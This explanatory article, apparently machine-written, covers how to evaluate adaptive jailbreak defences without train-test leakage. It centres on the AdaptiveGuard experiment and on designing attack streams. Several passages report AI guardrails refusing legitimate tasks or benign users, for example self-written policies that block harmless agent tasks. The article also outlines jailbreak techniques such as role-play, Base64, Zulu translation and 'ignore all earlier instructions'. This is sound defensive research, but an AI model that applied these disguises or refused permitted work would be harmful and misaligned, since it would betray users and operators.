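# How to evaluate adaptive jailbreak defences without train-test leakage

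## What an adaptive defence is and what counts as leakage

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give harmful help that it would otherwise refuse. Besides training models to refuse such requests, many developers add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the prompt or the answer and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Most guardrails are static, meaning the developer trains them once, before release. An adaptive defence continues to update its weights, stored examples or rules after release in response to the attacks it receives. This is attractive because attackers keep inventing new ways to disguise harmful requests, but it also makes the defence hard to evaluate. Evaluators can test a static filter on any attacks that its developer kept out of training, whereas an adaptive defence learns from attacks during normal use, so a careless test will score it on prompts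 it has already learned from.

A jailbreak combines a payload, which is the forbidden request, with a technique, which is the method of disguising it. Suppose that a model must never disclose where a birthday cake is hidden. The payload is then "Where is the cake?" One attacker might ask for a scene from a novel in which a detective tells her apprentice where the cake is. Another might send the string V2hlcmUgaXMgdGhlIGNha2U/ and ask the model to decode it and reply. Both attacks have the same payload, but the first uses role-play and the second uses Base64 encoding, a standard way of writing data in 64 plain characters. Changing the novel to a stage play would give a variant of the role-play technique.

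Disguising an unsafe request can make a filter much less likely to catch it. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 unsafe requests with three techniques. LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail, caught 72% of the plain requests, but only 50% under a template called SmartGPT, 20% inside program code and 12% in Base64. The payload can also be new. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a bank whose guardrail let through customers' requests for help with gambling, in ordinary wording, because it had not been trained on that subject. The term "an unseen attack" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the technique, the payload or both are new.

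### Three kinds of update

Some adaptive defences fine-tune a classifier, which means they continue its training on new attacks. AdaptiveGuard, built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, trains only on prompts that lie far enough from its original training data to count as novel. It adjusts only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). The production system of Ming and colleagues works in rounds. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 illustrations, language models write about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains a guardrail of 1.7 billion parameters. For a new attack technique, the system uses the illustrations only to derive rewriting rules, which it applies to a stock of plain requests. An attack can therefore shape the weights even when the training set contains no copy of it.

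Other defences adapt by writing to a memory instead of changing the model's weights, and they retrieve entries that resemble the incoming prompt. Each entry in *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the conditions for blocking a kind of attack with the conditions for permitting a similar but harmless request, and a language model reads the relevant entries before it judges the prompt. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a memory of hidden states, the numerical representations inside a model, with separate banks for attacks and benign samples. The system keeps new samples in a short-term store and does not retrieve them until it has promoted them.

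The remaining kind of update adds rules or prompt text. The defence in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) starts with an empty rule book. When an attack succeeds, a language model writes a rule of the form "if the request uses this wrapper, apply this refusal constraint", and the system applies at most two matching rules to any later prompt. This differs little from a memory update, since the rule book is also a store that the system searches.

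Ming and colleagues doubt that either alternative to retraining, accumulating rules or storing attacks in a memory, will generalise well. They argue that rules will not match an attack of a truly new form, and that a memory cannot store an attack before meeting it and generalises weakly to variants. Choi and colleagues report a more favourable result for their own design. When they filled its memory from one technique and tested it on others, it kept on average 87% of its combined score for blocking attacks and admitting benign prompts. Whether a given defence generalises therefore has to be tested, and the result is only as trustworthy as the separation between the data the defence learned from and the test data.

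### Notation

The same notation covers all three kinds. Let x_1, x_2, …, x_T be the stream, the ordered sequence of harmful and benign prompts that the defence receives, and let y_t be the true label of prompt x_t. The defence state S_t is everything an update can change (weights, stored examples, rules and thresholds), as it stands when x_t arrives. The defence then does two things.

Prediction: f(x_t; S_t)

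Update: S_(t+1) = U(S_t, x_t, feedback)

Feedback is whatever the system learns about x_t apart from the prompt, such as an analyst's label or a second model's verdict. It may differ from y_t, which a deployed system never sees. Hu and Hooi write the same scheme with a rule memory R_t, where R_1 is empty and R_(t+1) = R_t whenever their detector finds no violation. Choi and colleagues use a memory as the state and update it from M_t to M_(t+1). In AdaptiveGuard, the state includes the current weights, and U is a LoRA training step. The frozen control has updating switched off, so S_t = S_1 for every t.

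Unrolling the update shows where test information can enter the defence. S_t depends on the starting state S_1, every earlier prompt and its feedback, and the design of U. The prediction depends on all of these and on the design of f.

### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data, and is absent from the population they make claims about. The paper reports leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields. Applied to an adaptive defence, this definition means that a test prompt x leaks if information about x or its label reaches the defence state, or influences the choice of f and U, before f scores x, and the situation described in the claim would not have supplied that information.

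In the crudest case, the defence updates on x itself before it is scored on x. Predicting first and updating afterwards prevents this, but it doesn't prevent leakage from a near-copy of x earlier in the stream. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review that found data leakage in 57% of the papers on language-model security it considered, includes a controlled experiment on the effect of leakage. The experimenters fine-tuned models to detect vulnerable code while adding growing portions of the test set to the training data. With 20% of the test set leaked, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and the rise was nearly linear in the amount leaked. Leakage very probably raises scores in jailbreak detection too, though the size of the effect may differ.

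Test prompts can also be in S_1 before the stream begins. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that automatically fills its stores with prompts and responses from popular public jailbreak datasets and with summaries of attack strategies from newly published papers. This is a sensible way to keep a product current, but evaluators also take their benchmarks from popular datasets. Unless someone checks the stores for overlap with the benchmark, a high score may only show that the defence matched test prompts to copies it had already stored.

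Test information can also leak through a person, even if no test prompt enters the defence's state. Suppose a researcher tries ten learning rates, scores each resulting version on the same 50 held-out jailbreaks and reports the best score. If every version would catch 80% of such attacks in the long run, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the researcher would report roughly 89%. Versions tested on the same prompts tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list such tuning among the ways people overfit a hold-out set, along with stopping conditions and an analyst's decisions between runs.

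*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes the process with the formula H_(t+1) = U(H_t, g(H_t, D_test)), where H_t is the current model, D_test is the test set, g is what the developer sees of the result, and U is the developer's update rule. This closely resembles how an adaptive defence updates itself, so a developer who revises such a defence adds a second update rule on top of the defence's own. Using a fresh test set for every revision removes the dependence on earlier test results, but it requires more data. By the paper's bounds, estimating the performance of ten models fixed in advance to within 5 points, with 95% confidence for all ten together, takes about 1,200 test examples. If each model depends on the last result and gets a fresh test set, the total is about 12,000.

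### Four claims that a test may support

The last condition in the definition, about what the claimed situation would have supplied, makes leakage depend on the claim being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim is about a population with the same dependence. In their example, a medical study tests on patients who also appear in its training data, which is an error if the claim is about new patients. Evaluations of adaptive defences make at least four different claims, and each allows the state to contain different information.

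| Claim | What the state may contain | What would leak |
|---|---|---|
| The defence blocks a technique it has never seen | Other techniques | Any example of the tested technique, or a setting tuned on one |
| It learns a technique after a few examples | A stated number of examples of that technique | The test prompts or near-copies of them |
| It keeps its earlier protection | Earlier attacks and ordinary prompts, learned in their turn | The prompts that will measure retention |
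| It spares benign users | Benign prompts from other sources or users | The benign test prompts, or others made from the same template |

One experiment by Choi and colleagues bears on two of these claims, but each claim needs a different number. They withheld a persuasion technique called PAP while filling the memory from five other techniques, then sent in a stream of PAP attacks on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for tool-using agents. With the memory frozen, 73.9% of the attacks succeeded. With updating on, the success rate had fallen to 34.5% by the last part of the stream. They argue that this is not leakage, because no behaviour repeats and the system judges every query before learning from it. They are right if the claim is about learning a technique. But by then the memory had drawn on up to 176 examples of PAP, so it would be serious leakage to report 34.5%, rather than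 the 73.9% measured with frozen memory, as the success rate for a technique the defence has never seen.

Payloads cause the same problem, but less visibly. A defence might learn from role-play prompts about the cake and then be tested on a persuasion prompt in which a doctor urgently needs to know where the cake is. The technique is new, but a filter that has only learned to react to the word "cake" will block the prompt without having learned anything about persuasion. The split is clean if the operator claims only to catch known harms requested through new techniques, but it leaks if the claim extends to new harms.

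Results on benign prompts need separate scrutiny. In the streams used by Choi and colleagues, every harmful prompt has a benign twin that resembles it, and the memory learns from these pairs. Benign scores on new twins are good evidence of how the defence handles innocent requests that look like attacks, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a bank's daily traffic, so Choi and colleagues separately tested it on benign prompts written by other researchers.

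### ASR, DSR and FRR

Three rates recur in this literature.

- Attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful attempts that succeed under the study's stated criterion.
- Defence success rate (DSR): the share of jailbreak prompts that the guardrail labels unsafe.
- False refusal rate (FRR): the share of benign prompts that the system refuses. For a classifier on its own, the usual name is false positive rate.

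ASR can depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack. Hu and Hooi scored the ReNeLLM attack against an undefended model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways. The ASR was 97% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 27% when they counted only answers that a judge model rated at least 7 out of 10 for harm.

It is tempting to treat DSR as 1 minus ASR, but the two describe different objects. DSR belongs to the guardrail. ASR belongs to the guardrail and the model together, because a prompt that slips past the filter still has to get a harmful answer out of a model with its own training to refuse. For a guardrail that reads prompts,

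ASR = (1 − DSR) × q,

where q is the share of the missed prompts that the model answers harmfully. Only when q = 1 does the shortcut hold.

Two tests of a guardrail can give nearly the same DSR but very different ASRs. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard in front of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali. The guardrail let through 95.2% of them, for a DSR of 4.8%. The ASR was still only 4.4%, the same as with no guardrail, because the model itself refused most of the prompts. Against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, the guardrail let everything through, for a DSR of 0%, and the ASR was 91%.

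The difference also affects what an adaptive defence can learn from. Hu and Hooi's system writes a rule only when its detector finds that an attack has succeeded, so its state doesn't change when the rules miss a prompt but the model refuses it. AdaptiveGuard updates on prompts that look novel, whether or not the model it protects would have answered them. The two would therefore learn different things from the same stream of prompts, and changing the protected model could change what Hu and Hooi's system learns even if the prompts stayed the same.

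## The AdaptiveGuard experiment step by step

AdaptiveGuard is a good case study because its evaluation combines several precautions. The attacks arrive in waves, the guardrail classifies each prompt before learning from it, some prompts in every wave are held out of training, and the compared runs start from the same point. Yang and colleagues presented the work at ASE 2025, a software engineering conference. Some of them work at Transurban, a toll-road operator that replaced a menu-driven customer assistant with one built on a language model. Customers can now make forbidden requests that the menu did not allow, such as telling the assistant to ignore all earlier instructions and explain how to drive through a toll point for free.

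### How AdaptiveGuard learns from a prompt

For each prompt, AdaptiveGuard computes a label (safe or unsafe) and, to decide whether to update, a measure of how unfamiliar the prompt is. For this measure, the system takes a numerical representation f(x) of the prompt from the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt in the original training data:

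d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average representation of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. The formula scales distance by this variation, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little. In one dimension, if the training prompts have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a prompt at 16 has a distance of 3. When the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data, and updates on it. The 99th percentile of the distances in the training data worked best as the threshold.

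The update itself uses LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r (the rank) is the inner dimension they share, and α is a scaling constant. Yang and colleagues set both r and α to 32, so the scaling factor is 1. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a common size in the smallest GPT-2, has 589,824 entries. The correction for a matrix of that size has 2 × 768 × 32 = 49,152 trainable numbers, about 8% as many. Updating takes little compute because the original weights stay fixed, which is also meant to limit forgetting. Each update trains once on a single prompt, which took 0.6 seconds for AdaptiveGuard.

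### From 1,050 prompts to ten waves

Yang and colleagues sampled 1,050 unsafe prompts from the test portion of Aegis, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts in plain language. They divided these evenly among ten jailbreak techniques, so each technique had 105 prompts and no prompt was used with more than one technique. AIM, DAN and SmartGPT wrap the original prompt in a prepared template. Three other techniques transform the prompt itself by encoding it in Base64, shifting its letters with a Caesar cipher, or translating it into Zulu. Code Chameleon hides the prompt in program code. The remaining techniques are Deep Inception, Self Cipher and a combined technique that dictates how the answer must begin and forbids the usual phrases of refusal.

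They then ran the novelty detector on all 1,050 jailbreaks and kept the 992 it flagged. This is 94.5%, slightly below the 95.5% recall they report for the detector, and they do not explain the difference. They set aside 50 prompts from each technique as a hold-out set, 500 in total. This left 492 for updating, or about 49 per wave, which they round to 50.

Each wave contains a single technique and proceeds as follows:

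1. The experimenters load the starting checkpoint.
2. The guardrail classifies the next update prompt, and the experimenters log the result.
3. The guardrail takes one LoRA step on the same prompt, with the label "unsafe".
4. The guardrail classifies the 50 held-out prompts, which gives the DSR after that step.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the update prompts run out.

The next wave starts again from the checkpoint in step 1, so nothing learned in one wave carries over to the next. Although Yang and colleagues describe the waves as sequential, to imitate attackers who invent one technique after another, the main experiment is ten separate short experiments, and their order should make no difference.

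### How quickly the guardrails adapted

The experiment compared AdaptiveGuard with the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, which received the same kind of LoRA updates. Each of the three guardrails also had a frozen control.

| | AdaptiveGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to best DSR, range over waves | 2 to 38 | 4 to 44 |
| Steps to best DSR, median | 2 | 4 |
| Steps on the AIM and SmartGPT templates | 2 | about 4 to 6 (8B version) |

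The best DSR is the highest DSR a guardrail reached in a wave, which may be below 100%. For AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues report a median of 100%, an average of 99% and a minimum of 90% across the ten waves. Base64 and Zulu took longer to learn than the templates, and both AdaptiveGuard and Llama Guard often levelled off at a lower DSR on these two attacks.

These results are good evidence that a small classifier can learn to recognise a technique from very few correctly labelled examples. They also show that the learning transfers to new payloads. Each jailbreak in the dataset came from a different unsafe prompt, so a guardrail that had only memorised the update prompts would not have improved on the hold-out set. This is useful to an operator who has just discovered that a particular template is circulating, especially as the updates needed only 1.3 GB of memory, against 27.1 GB for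 the larger Llama Guard.

The evidence that AdaptiveGuard learns faster than Llama Guard is weaker. The medians differ by two steps, or two prompts, and Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs with the prompts in another order. The ranking could change if the first two prompts of a wave were unusually instructive or uninstructive.

A perfect score on one wave's 50 prompts is also compatible with a long-run DSR in the mid-nineties. A guardrail that misses 6% of a technique's prompts on average would still catch all 50 with probability 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%.

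All of these systems are small guardrails, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 may not represent larger or newer models. Llama Guard has since reached version 4, which has 12 billion parameters and handles images as well as text, according to Turing Post. The experiment also has no protected model behind the guardrail, so the 100% doesn't measure how often a frontier system would give harmful answers.

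### What the order of prediction and update protects

Yang and colleagues say of the rule that the guardrail predicts first and updates afterwards: "This ensures no data leakage between training and evaluation." The claim is true of the logged predictions. In the notation introduced earlier, the logged result for an update prompt is f(x_t; S_t), and S_t contains nothing learned from x_t. But these are not the results that Yang and colleagues plot. Their curves show the DSR on the held-out prompts h_1, …, h_50:

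DSR_t = (number of held-out prompts labelled unsafe under S_(t+1)) / 50

This score doesn't depend on when the guardrail classified x_t. If the experimenters had broken the rule and updated on every x_t before logging a prediction for it, the logged predictions would be worthless, but the sequence of states and the DSR curve would be the same. Separating the update prompts from the held-out prompts protects the curve from leakage.

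The update and held-out prompts are separated only by payload. In the AIM wave, both sets use AIM, a published template, so any of the 50 held-out prompts may share nearly all its words with the prompt the guardrail has just trained on. The curve is therefore fair evidence that the guardrail can learn a known template from two examples, but not that it can block unseen techniques. Only the DSR at step 0, before any update in the wave, measures that.

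Shared wording may also explain why the templates took only two steps. A classifier that has learned a few characteristic phrases from the AIM template can recognise every other AIM prompt. Two Base64 strings that encode different requests can share very little visible text, so the guardrail has to learn what such strings look like in general. If this explanation is right, the median of two steps largely reflects how many of the ten techniques have easily recognisable surface features, and a different selection of attacks could give a very different median. Rewording the AIM template for the hold-out set would test this explanation directly.

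Yang and colleagues conclude that continual learning lets guardrails stay effective against "evolving and previously unseen jailbreak attacks". The experiment supports this if "unseen" means unseen before the wave began, but it doesn't show that the updated guardrail would recognise the next variant.

### The detector chose the test prompts

Both the update prompts and the held-out prompts come from the 992 jailbreaks that AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged. The adaptation experiment leaves out the 58 that the detector missed. Leaving them out of the updates is defensible, because in deployment the guardrail would not learn from a prompt its detector missed. That does not justify leaving them out of the hold-out set, because the guardrail would still have to classify them.

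Leaving out the 58 unflagged prompts has a limited effect on the average. If the guardrail caught all 992 flagged prompts and none of those 58, its DSR over the full set would be 94.5% instead of 100%. The missing prompts also may not have been the hard ones. The detector doesn't flag a prompt that lies close to either the average safe prompt or the average unsafe prompt. The classifier may well have already blocked the prompts near the unsafe average. The prompts that matter are those near the safe average, because they look like ordinary safe requests and may get past the classifier without triggering an update.

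The selection is more troubling for techniques outside the ten. A persuasion attack might use fluent, everyday English, like the one in which a doctor urgently needs to know where the cake is. If the detector flagged none of its prompts, the guardrail would never learn from the attack. The attack would also contribute no prompts to the hold-out set, so the failure could not lower the reported DSR. The selection rule therefore excludes the cases in which this kind of adaptive defence doesn't adapt. A fairer hold-out set would contain a random sample of all 105 prompts per technique, flagged or not.

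Yang and colleagues also used the same 1,050 prompts to choose the detector. They compared four detection methods at three thresholds each, then used the best of the twelve combinations to select the prompts for the adaptation experiment. This is the reuse described in the previous section, though here it probably had little effect. With 1,050 prompts, a recall of 95.5% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the measured recall of the best of twelve equally good detectors would exceed its true recall by about one point on average.

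The selection may also have biased the comparison in AdaptiveGuard's favour, because Llama Guard was not used to choose the prompts. The experiment includes only prompts that AdaptiveGuard's representation separates clearly from its training data, and these are plausibly also easier for AdaptiveGuard to learn. Llama Guard might have flagged a different set of 992. Running the experiment on all 1,050 prompts would show whether the selection affected the comparison.

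### A stream with only unsafe prompts

Every update in the experiment is labelled "unsafe", and so is every held-out prompt used to compute the DSR curves. A guardrail that blocked everything after its first update would therefore reach 100% after one step and beat every system in the study. Yang and colleagues check for this extreme case by testing each updated guardrail on 954 ordinary prompts, 314 of them safe. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score hardly changed on these prompts.

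Neither that check nor the rest of the experiment can show whether the guardrail has learned to find harmful requests inside a disguise or just to reject the disguise. All 314 safe prompts are in ordinary language, and none resembles the jailbreaks in form. If the guardrail learns from the Zulu wave that text in Zulu is unsafe, it will block all 50 held-out prompts, and its score on the safe prompts won't change, because none of them is in Zulu. But it will also refuse a Zulu-speaking driver who asks the toll assistant about an invoice. The same could happen to a programmer who pastes in harmless code, or to anyone whose message contains a Base64 string.

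For some operators, the cruder lesson of rejecting everything that uses a given technique would be good enough. A toll company can probably reject every message in a Caesar cipher, but it can't so easily reject a language, and a coding assistant can't reject code. To find out which lesson the guardrail has learned, the evaluators would need to put harmless requests through the same ten techniques and include some of them in the hold-out set. AdaptiveGuard's DSR curves don't penalise false alarms. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a study of guardrails that uses many of the same attacks, combines missed attacks and false alarms in one score, the geometric mean of the DSR and the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate enters as 1 minus its value, which the purpose of the score requires, a guardrail that blocks everything gets √(1 × 0) = 0.

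In deployment, the stream would also contain far more benign prompts than attacks, and the detector would flag some of them. Its reported precision of 96.8% implies that it flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts in the experiment, or 3.5%, but none of these entered the update stream. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts to an assistant were jailbreaks and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 95 jailbreaks and about 340 other prompts. More than three-quarters of the updates would then come from prompts that are not jailbreaks. Whether the guardrail could learn from such a mixture depends on who labels it. The experiment doesn't test this, because "unsafe" is the correct label for every prompt in its update stream.

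### The run without resets

Yang and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard through all ten techniques without resetting it, because an operator would not restore the original guardrail after every attack. In one version, the guardrail trained on every update prompt. In the other, it stopped training on each technique once its DSR on that technique reached 95%.

| Technique | DSR, all updates | DSR, early stopping |
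|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Zulu | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Each of the other eight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Yang and colleagues infer from this that AdaptiveGuard "retains knowledge of previously encountered" attacks, but the procedure they describe doesn't support that inference. They write that they measured DSR on the test set for the respective attack after each update, which most naturally means the attack the guardrail was learning at the time. If so, the score for the first technique dates from the first wave, before the nine later waves could erase anything. A guardrail that forgot each technique as soon as it started learning the next could produce the same column of perfect scores. To show retention, the experimenters would have to test the final guardrail on all ten hold-out sets again. They may have done so, but they don't mention it in their description.

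Forgetting may be unlikely here because, across the ten waves, the guardrail takes up to 492 updates in a row, all labelled "unsafe", without a single safe example in between. Later waves therefore never train it to label anything safe, and they may make it more likely to label anything unfamiliar as unsafe. The lowest DSR in any wave was 90% with resets, while every technique reached 100% without them. This could be because learning some disguises makes others easier to learn, which would be a real benefit of continuous updating, or because the guardrail has become more inclined to block everything. Results on safe prompts after the last wave would help to decide between these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report only DSR for this run.

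It would also help to know the DSR on each technique just before its wave began. If a guardrail had learned nine techniques and already blocked most examples of the tenth, that would show it can generalise to new disguises, provided it still admitted harmless prompts in the same form. Only the run without resets could have produced this evidence, and collecting it would have taken just one extra pass over each hold-out set.

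The early-stopping rule may also have leaked test data. Immediately after describing DSR on the test set, Yang and colleagues say that training halts at 95% DSR "on the current attack", but they do not specify which prompts they used to measure it. If they used the hold-out set, the test prompts determined how much training the guardrail received, and so leaked into its state even though it never trained on them. If they used the logged predictions on the update prompts, the hold-out set remained independent and the 0.98 is a fair estimate.

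The scores for Base64 and Zulu support the second reading, though not decisively. With 50 held-out prompts, 95% means at least 48 correct, but Base64 finished at 43 and Zulu at 46. If the hold-out set had been the trigger, neither technique would have met the condition, so training should have continued to the last update prompt. Yet Yang and colleagues say the scores are low because these attacks need more adaptation steps, which makes sense only if training stopped too soon. However, the guardrail might have used up all its Base64 prompts without reaching 95%, because it had learned less from the shortened waves before. Or, if the scores date from the end of the run, it might have reached 95% on Base64 and then fallen to 86% through forgetting during later waves. Anyone who wants to rely on the 0.98 should first look for the stopping rule in the code that Yang and colleagues released.

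A guardrail whose true DSR on a technique is 90% has an 11% chance of getting at least 48 of 50 random prompts right, and so of stopping too early with a score that is too high. Checking after every update gives it many such chances, and ten independent checks would raise the probability to 69%. Successive checks on the same 50 prompts are far from independent, so the real probability lies between 11% and 69%, but the error always favours the guardrail. Experimenters could avoid it by using a few prompts from each wave to decide when to stop and scoring the guardrail on others.

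## Building the sequence of attacks

An adaptive defence learns from the attacks it sees, so its score on any attack depends partly on what came before. The main AdaptiveGuard experiment avoided this by resetting the guardrail after each wave. An evaluator who does not reset the defence has to decide how to group the attacks into waves, how long each wave lasts, whether old attacks return, how many benign prompts to mix in, and who sets the order.

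### Waves, returns and benign traffic

Evaluators can group attacks into stages by technique, by period, or by the version of the attacker that produced them. They can also start a new stage whenever the defence has collected enough labelled attacks to learn from, as *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) does for attacks on image classifiers. A stage may then contain one kind of attack or several.

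Waves of a single technique are easy to interpret, but they make the next attack predictable. If the last three attacks were in Base64, the next one probably is too, and a defence that simply blocked anything resembling the last few attacks would do well. Overlapping the waves makes the next attack harder to predict. An evaluator might take 70% of a wave's attacks from the new technique and the rest from earlier ones. This is also closer to real traffic, since attackers don't all abandon a technique at the same time.

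The length of a wave affects which defences can learn from it. Ming and colleagues' production system needs at least 30 examples of a new threat before it retrains. If its staff could collect these only from the stream, waves of 20 attacks would never trigger an update, while a defence that stores attacks in memory one by one could learn from each of the 20. Very long waves favour defences that learn slowly, because a final score doesn't show how many attacks got through before the defence adapted.

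Repeating an attack technique after several other waves tests whether the defence still recognises it, but also gives the defence a chance to train on it again. The system in *Continual Adversarial Defense* discards new examples it already classifies correctly, so a repeated attack causes no training unless the defence has forgotten it. A defence without such a filter trains on the attack again, and its later scores on that technique reflect both rounds of training. To measure forgetting, the evaluator therefore has to use scores from before the second round.

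The benign prompts in a stream affect what the defence learns. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail in rounds of 500 prompts, 450 of them benign, and disguised half of the benign prompts with the same techniques as the attacks. The finished guardrail admitted 80% of the harmless requests in JBB-Benign, a test of over-refusal. It admitted 59% when they trained it without disguising the benign prompts, and 25% when they trained it without any benign prompts. Both of these versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one, so they would have ranked higher on a stream of attacks alone, like AdaptiveGuard's.

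A defence can also learn from benign prompts to block legitimate tasks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a security policy whenever a judge model finds that an AI agent has done something harmful. Some legitimate tasks in the tests involved steps that look harmful in isolation, such as paying an investigator through an anonymous web service. The judge marked these as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate tasks. The agent scored 64.7% on benign tasks with a fixed set of policies learned from attacks and 63.1% when the system kept learning from the benign stream. An evaluator who sends benign prompts only after switching off updates would miss this small loss.

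The remaining choice is who sets the order, and the main ways of building a sequence differ most on this.

| | Waves by technique | Dated sequence | Attacks on the current defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the order | The evaluator | The calendar | The attacker, in response to the defence |
| Does every defence get the same prompts? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the evaluator change the order? | Freely | Only by giving up the dates | Only the order of the harmful goals |
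| Best suited to measuring | How fast a defence learns particular techniques | How a defence ages under past traffic | How it holds up against an opponent who responds |

### Running the waves in several orders

Evaluators who group attacks by technique usually have no natural order for them, and an arbitrary order can mislead. Suppose a defence needs 20 examples to learn its first encoding but only 5 to learn a second, because it has already learned to treat unreadable text as suspicious. If the encodings are Base64 and the Caesar cipher, whichever comes first will look four times as hard to learn. Averaging over both orders gives 12.5 examples for each.

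A controlled permutation runs the same experiment with the waves in a different order and changes nothing else. The starting checkpoint, the prompts in each wave, their order within the wave and the hold-out sets all stay the same. Ten techniques have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a small, balanced selection removes the most obvious biases. With four techniques, four orders are enough:

| Run | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Fourth wave |
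|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play | Base64 | Persuasion | Zulu |
| 2 | Base64 | Zulu | Role-play | Persuasion |
| 3 | Zulu | Persuasion | Base64 | Role-play |
| 4 | Persuasion | Role-play | Zulu | Base64 |

Each technique appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Ten orders do this for ten techniques, since they contain 90 adjacent pairs, one for each ordered pair of techniques. This balances the effects of position and of the immediately preceding wave, but not those of longer histories, such as learning two encodings before a third.

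Testing a defence on several orders also shows how much its result depends on luck. If its final score varies between orders with a standard deviation of 4 points, a single run isn't enough to show that it beats a rival by 3 points. Averaging over ten randomly chosen orders reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points, and running both defences on the same orders allows them to be compared order by order. The worst result is also worth reporting, because an attacker who discovers that learning one technique makes the defence forget another can use them in that order.

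Some attacks should come after others. If the aim is to test whether the defence can recognise a combination of attacks it has already seen, an attack that puts a Base64 string inside a role-play should come after both the Base64 and the role-play attacks. The evaluator can keep these orderings fixed and permute everything else.

*Continual Adversarial Defense*, by Wang and colleagues, provides a useful early model for sequences of this kind. An attack slightly alters a picture so that an image classifier mistakes, say, a cat for a truck. Wang and colleagues first train the defence fully on one known attack. At each later stage, they give it K labelled examples of each of the N classes of picture, altered by a new attack. They then test it on unaltered pictures and on every attack so far, so stage 5 includes tests on the attacks from stages 0 to 4.

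Wang and colleagues report that performance levels off as the number of attacks grows, and suggest that a defence adapted to sufficiently diverse attacks might stay effective. They also note that some attacks are similar enough for training on one to help against another. If the later attacks in a sequence resemble the earlier ones, performance will level off even though a truly different attack would still succeed. Running the sequence in other orders, some with the most unusual attacks last, would show whether performance levelled off because the defence had become broadly effective or because the later attacks resembled the earlier ones.

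The other feature is a mild form of leakage. Before the sequence starts, the defence reserves space in its classifier for N × T future classes, where T is the number of stages to come. In deployment, nobody would know in advance how many kinds of attack the system would face. This probably matters little if the defence reserves far more space than it needs, and an evaluator can check by running more than T stages.

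### A year of dated jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) arranges prompts by date to avoid an arbitrary order. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. It covers only handwritten jailbreaks that work in a single message and can carry any payload. Piet and colleagues call the reusable text around the payload an exploit. The prompts come from three sources, so their dates do not all mean the same thing.

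| Source | Prompts in the dataset | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakChat, a website where users shared exploits and voted on them | 3,000 jailbreaks, made from 76 exploits | A simulated use, based on real votes |
| JailbreakHub, a collection from forums and prompt-sharing sites | About 900 jailbreaks | The appearance of a real prompt on one of those sites |
| WildChat, a log of conversations with a public chatbot | 19,650 benign prompts and 54 jailbreaks | A real message to a chatbot |

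More than three-quarters of the jailbreaks therefore come from a simulation of popularity, which works as follows:

1. Piet and colleagues collected vote counts from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat and estimated the counts between copies by drawing straight lines.
2. For each exploit they found the peak day, on which it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). They treated this as the day the exploit first appeared and discarded its earlier history.
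3. For every day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. Each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice, who prefers exploits with many votes, or an experienced user, who prefers exploits that are gaining votes quickly.

If v_i is the number of net votes for exploit i, and v′_i is the rate at which that number is rising, the chance of drawing it is

P(i) = ½ × v_i / Σv_j + ½ × v′_i / Σv′_j,

with negative values counted as zero. Suppose that exploit A has 300 votes and gains 1 a day, B has 100 and gains 9 a day, and C has 100 and is losing votes. A novice picks A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and an experienced user with probabilities of 10%, 90% and 0%. The day's ten jailbreaks would on average include 3.5 copies of A, 5.5 of B and 1 of C.

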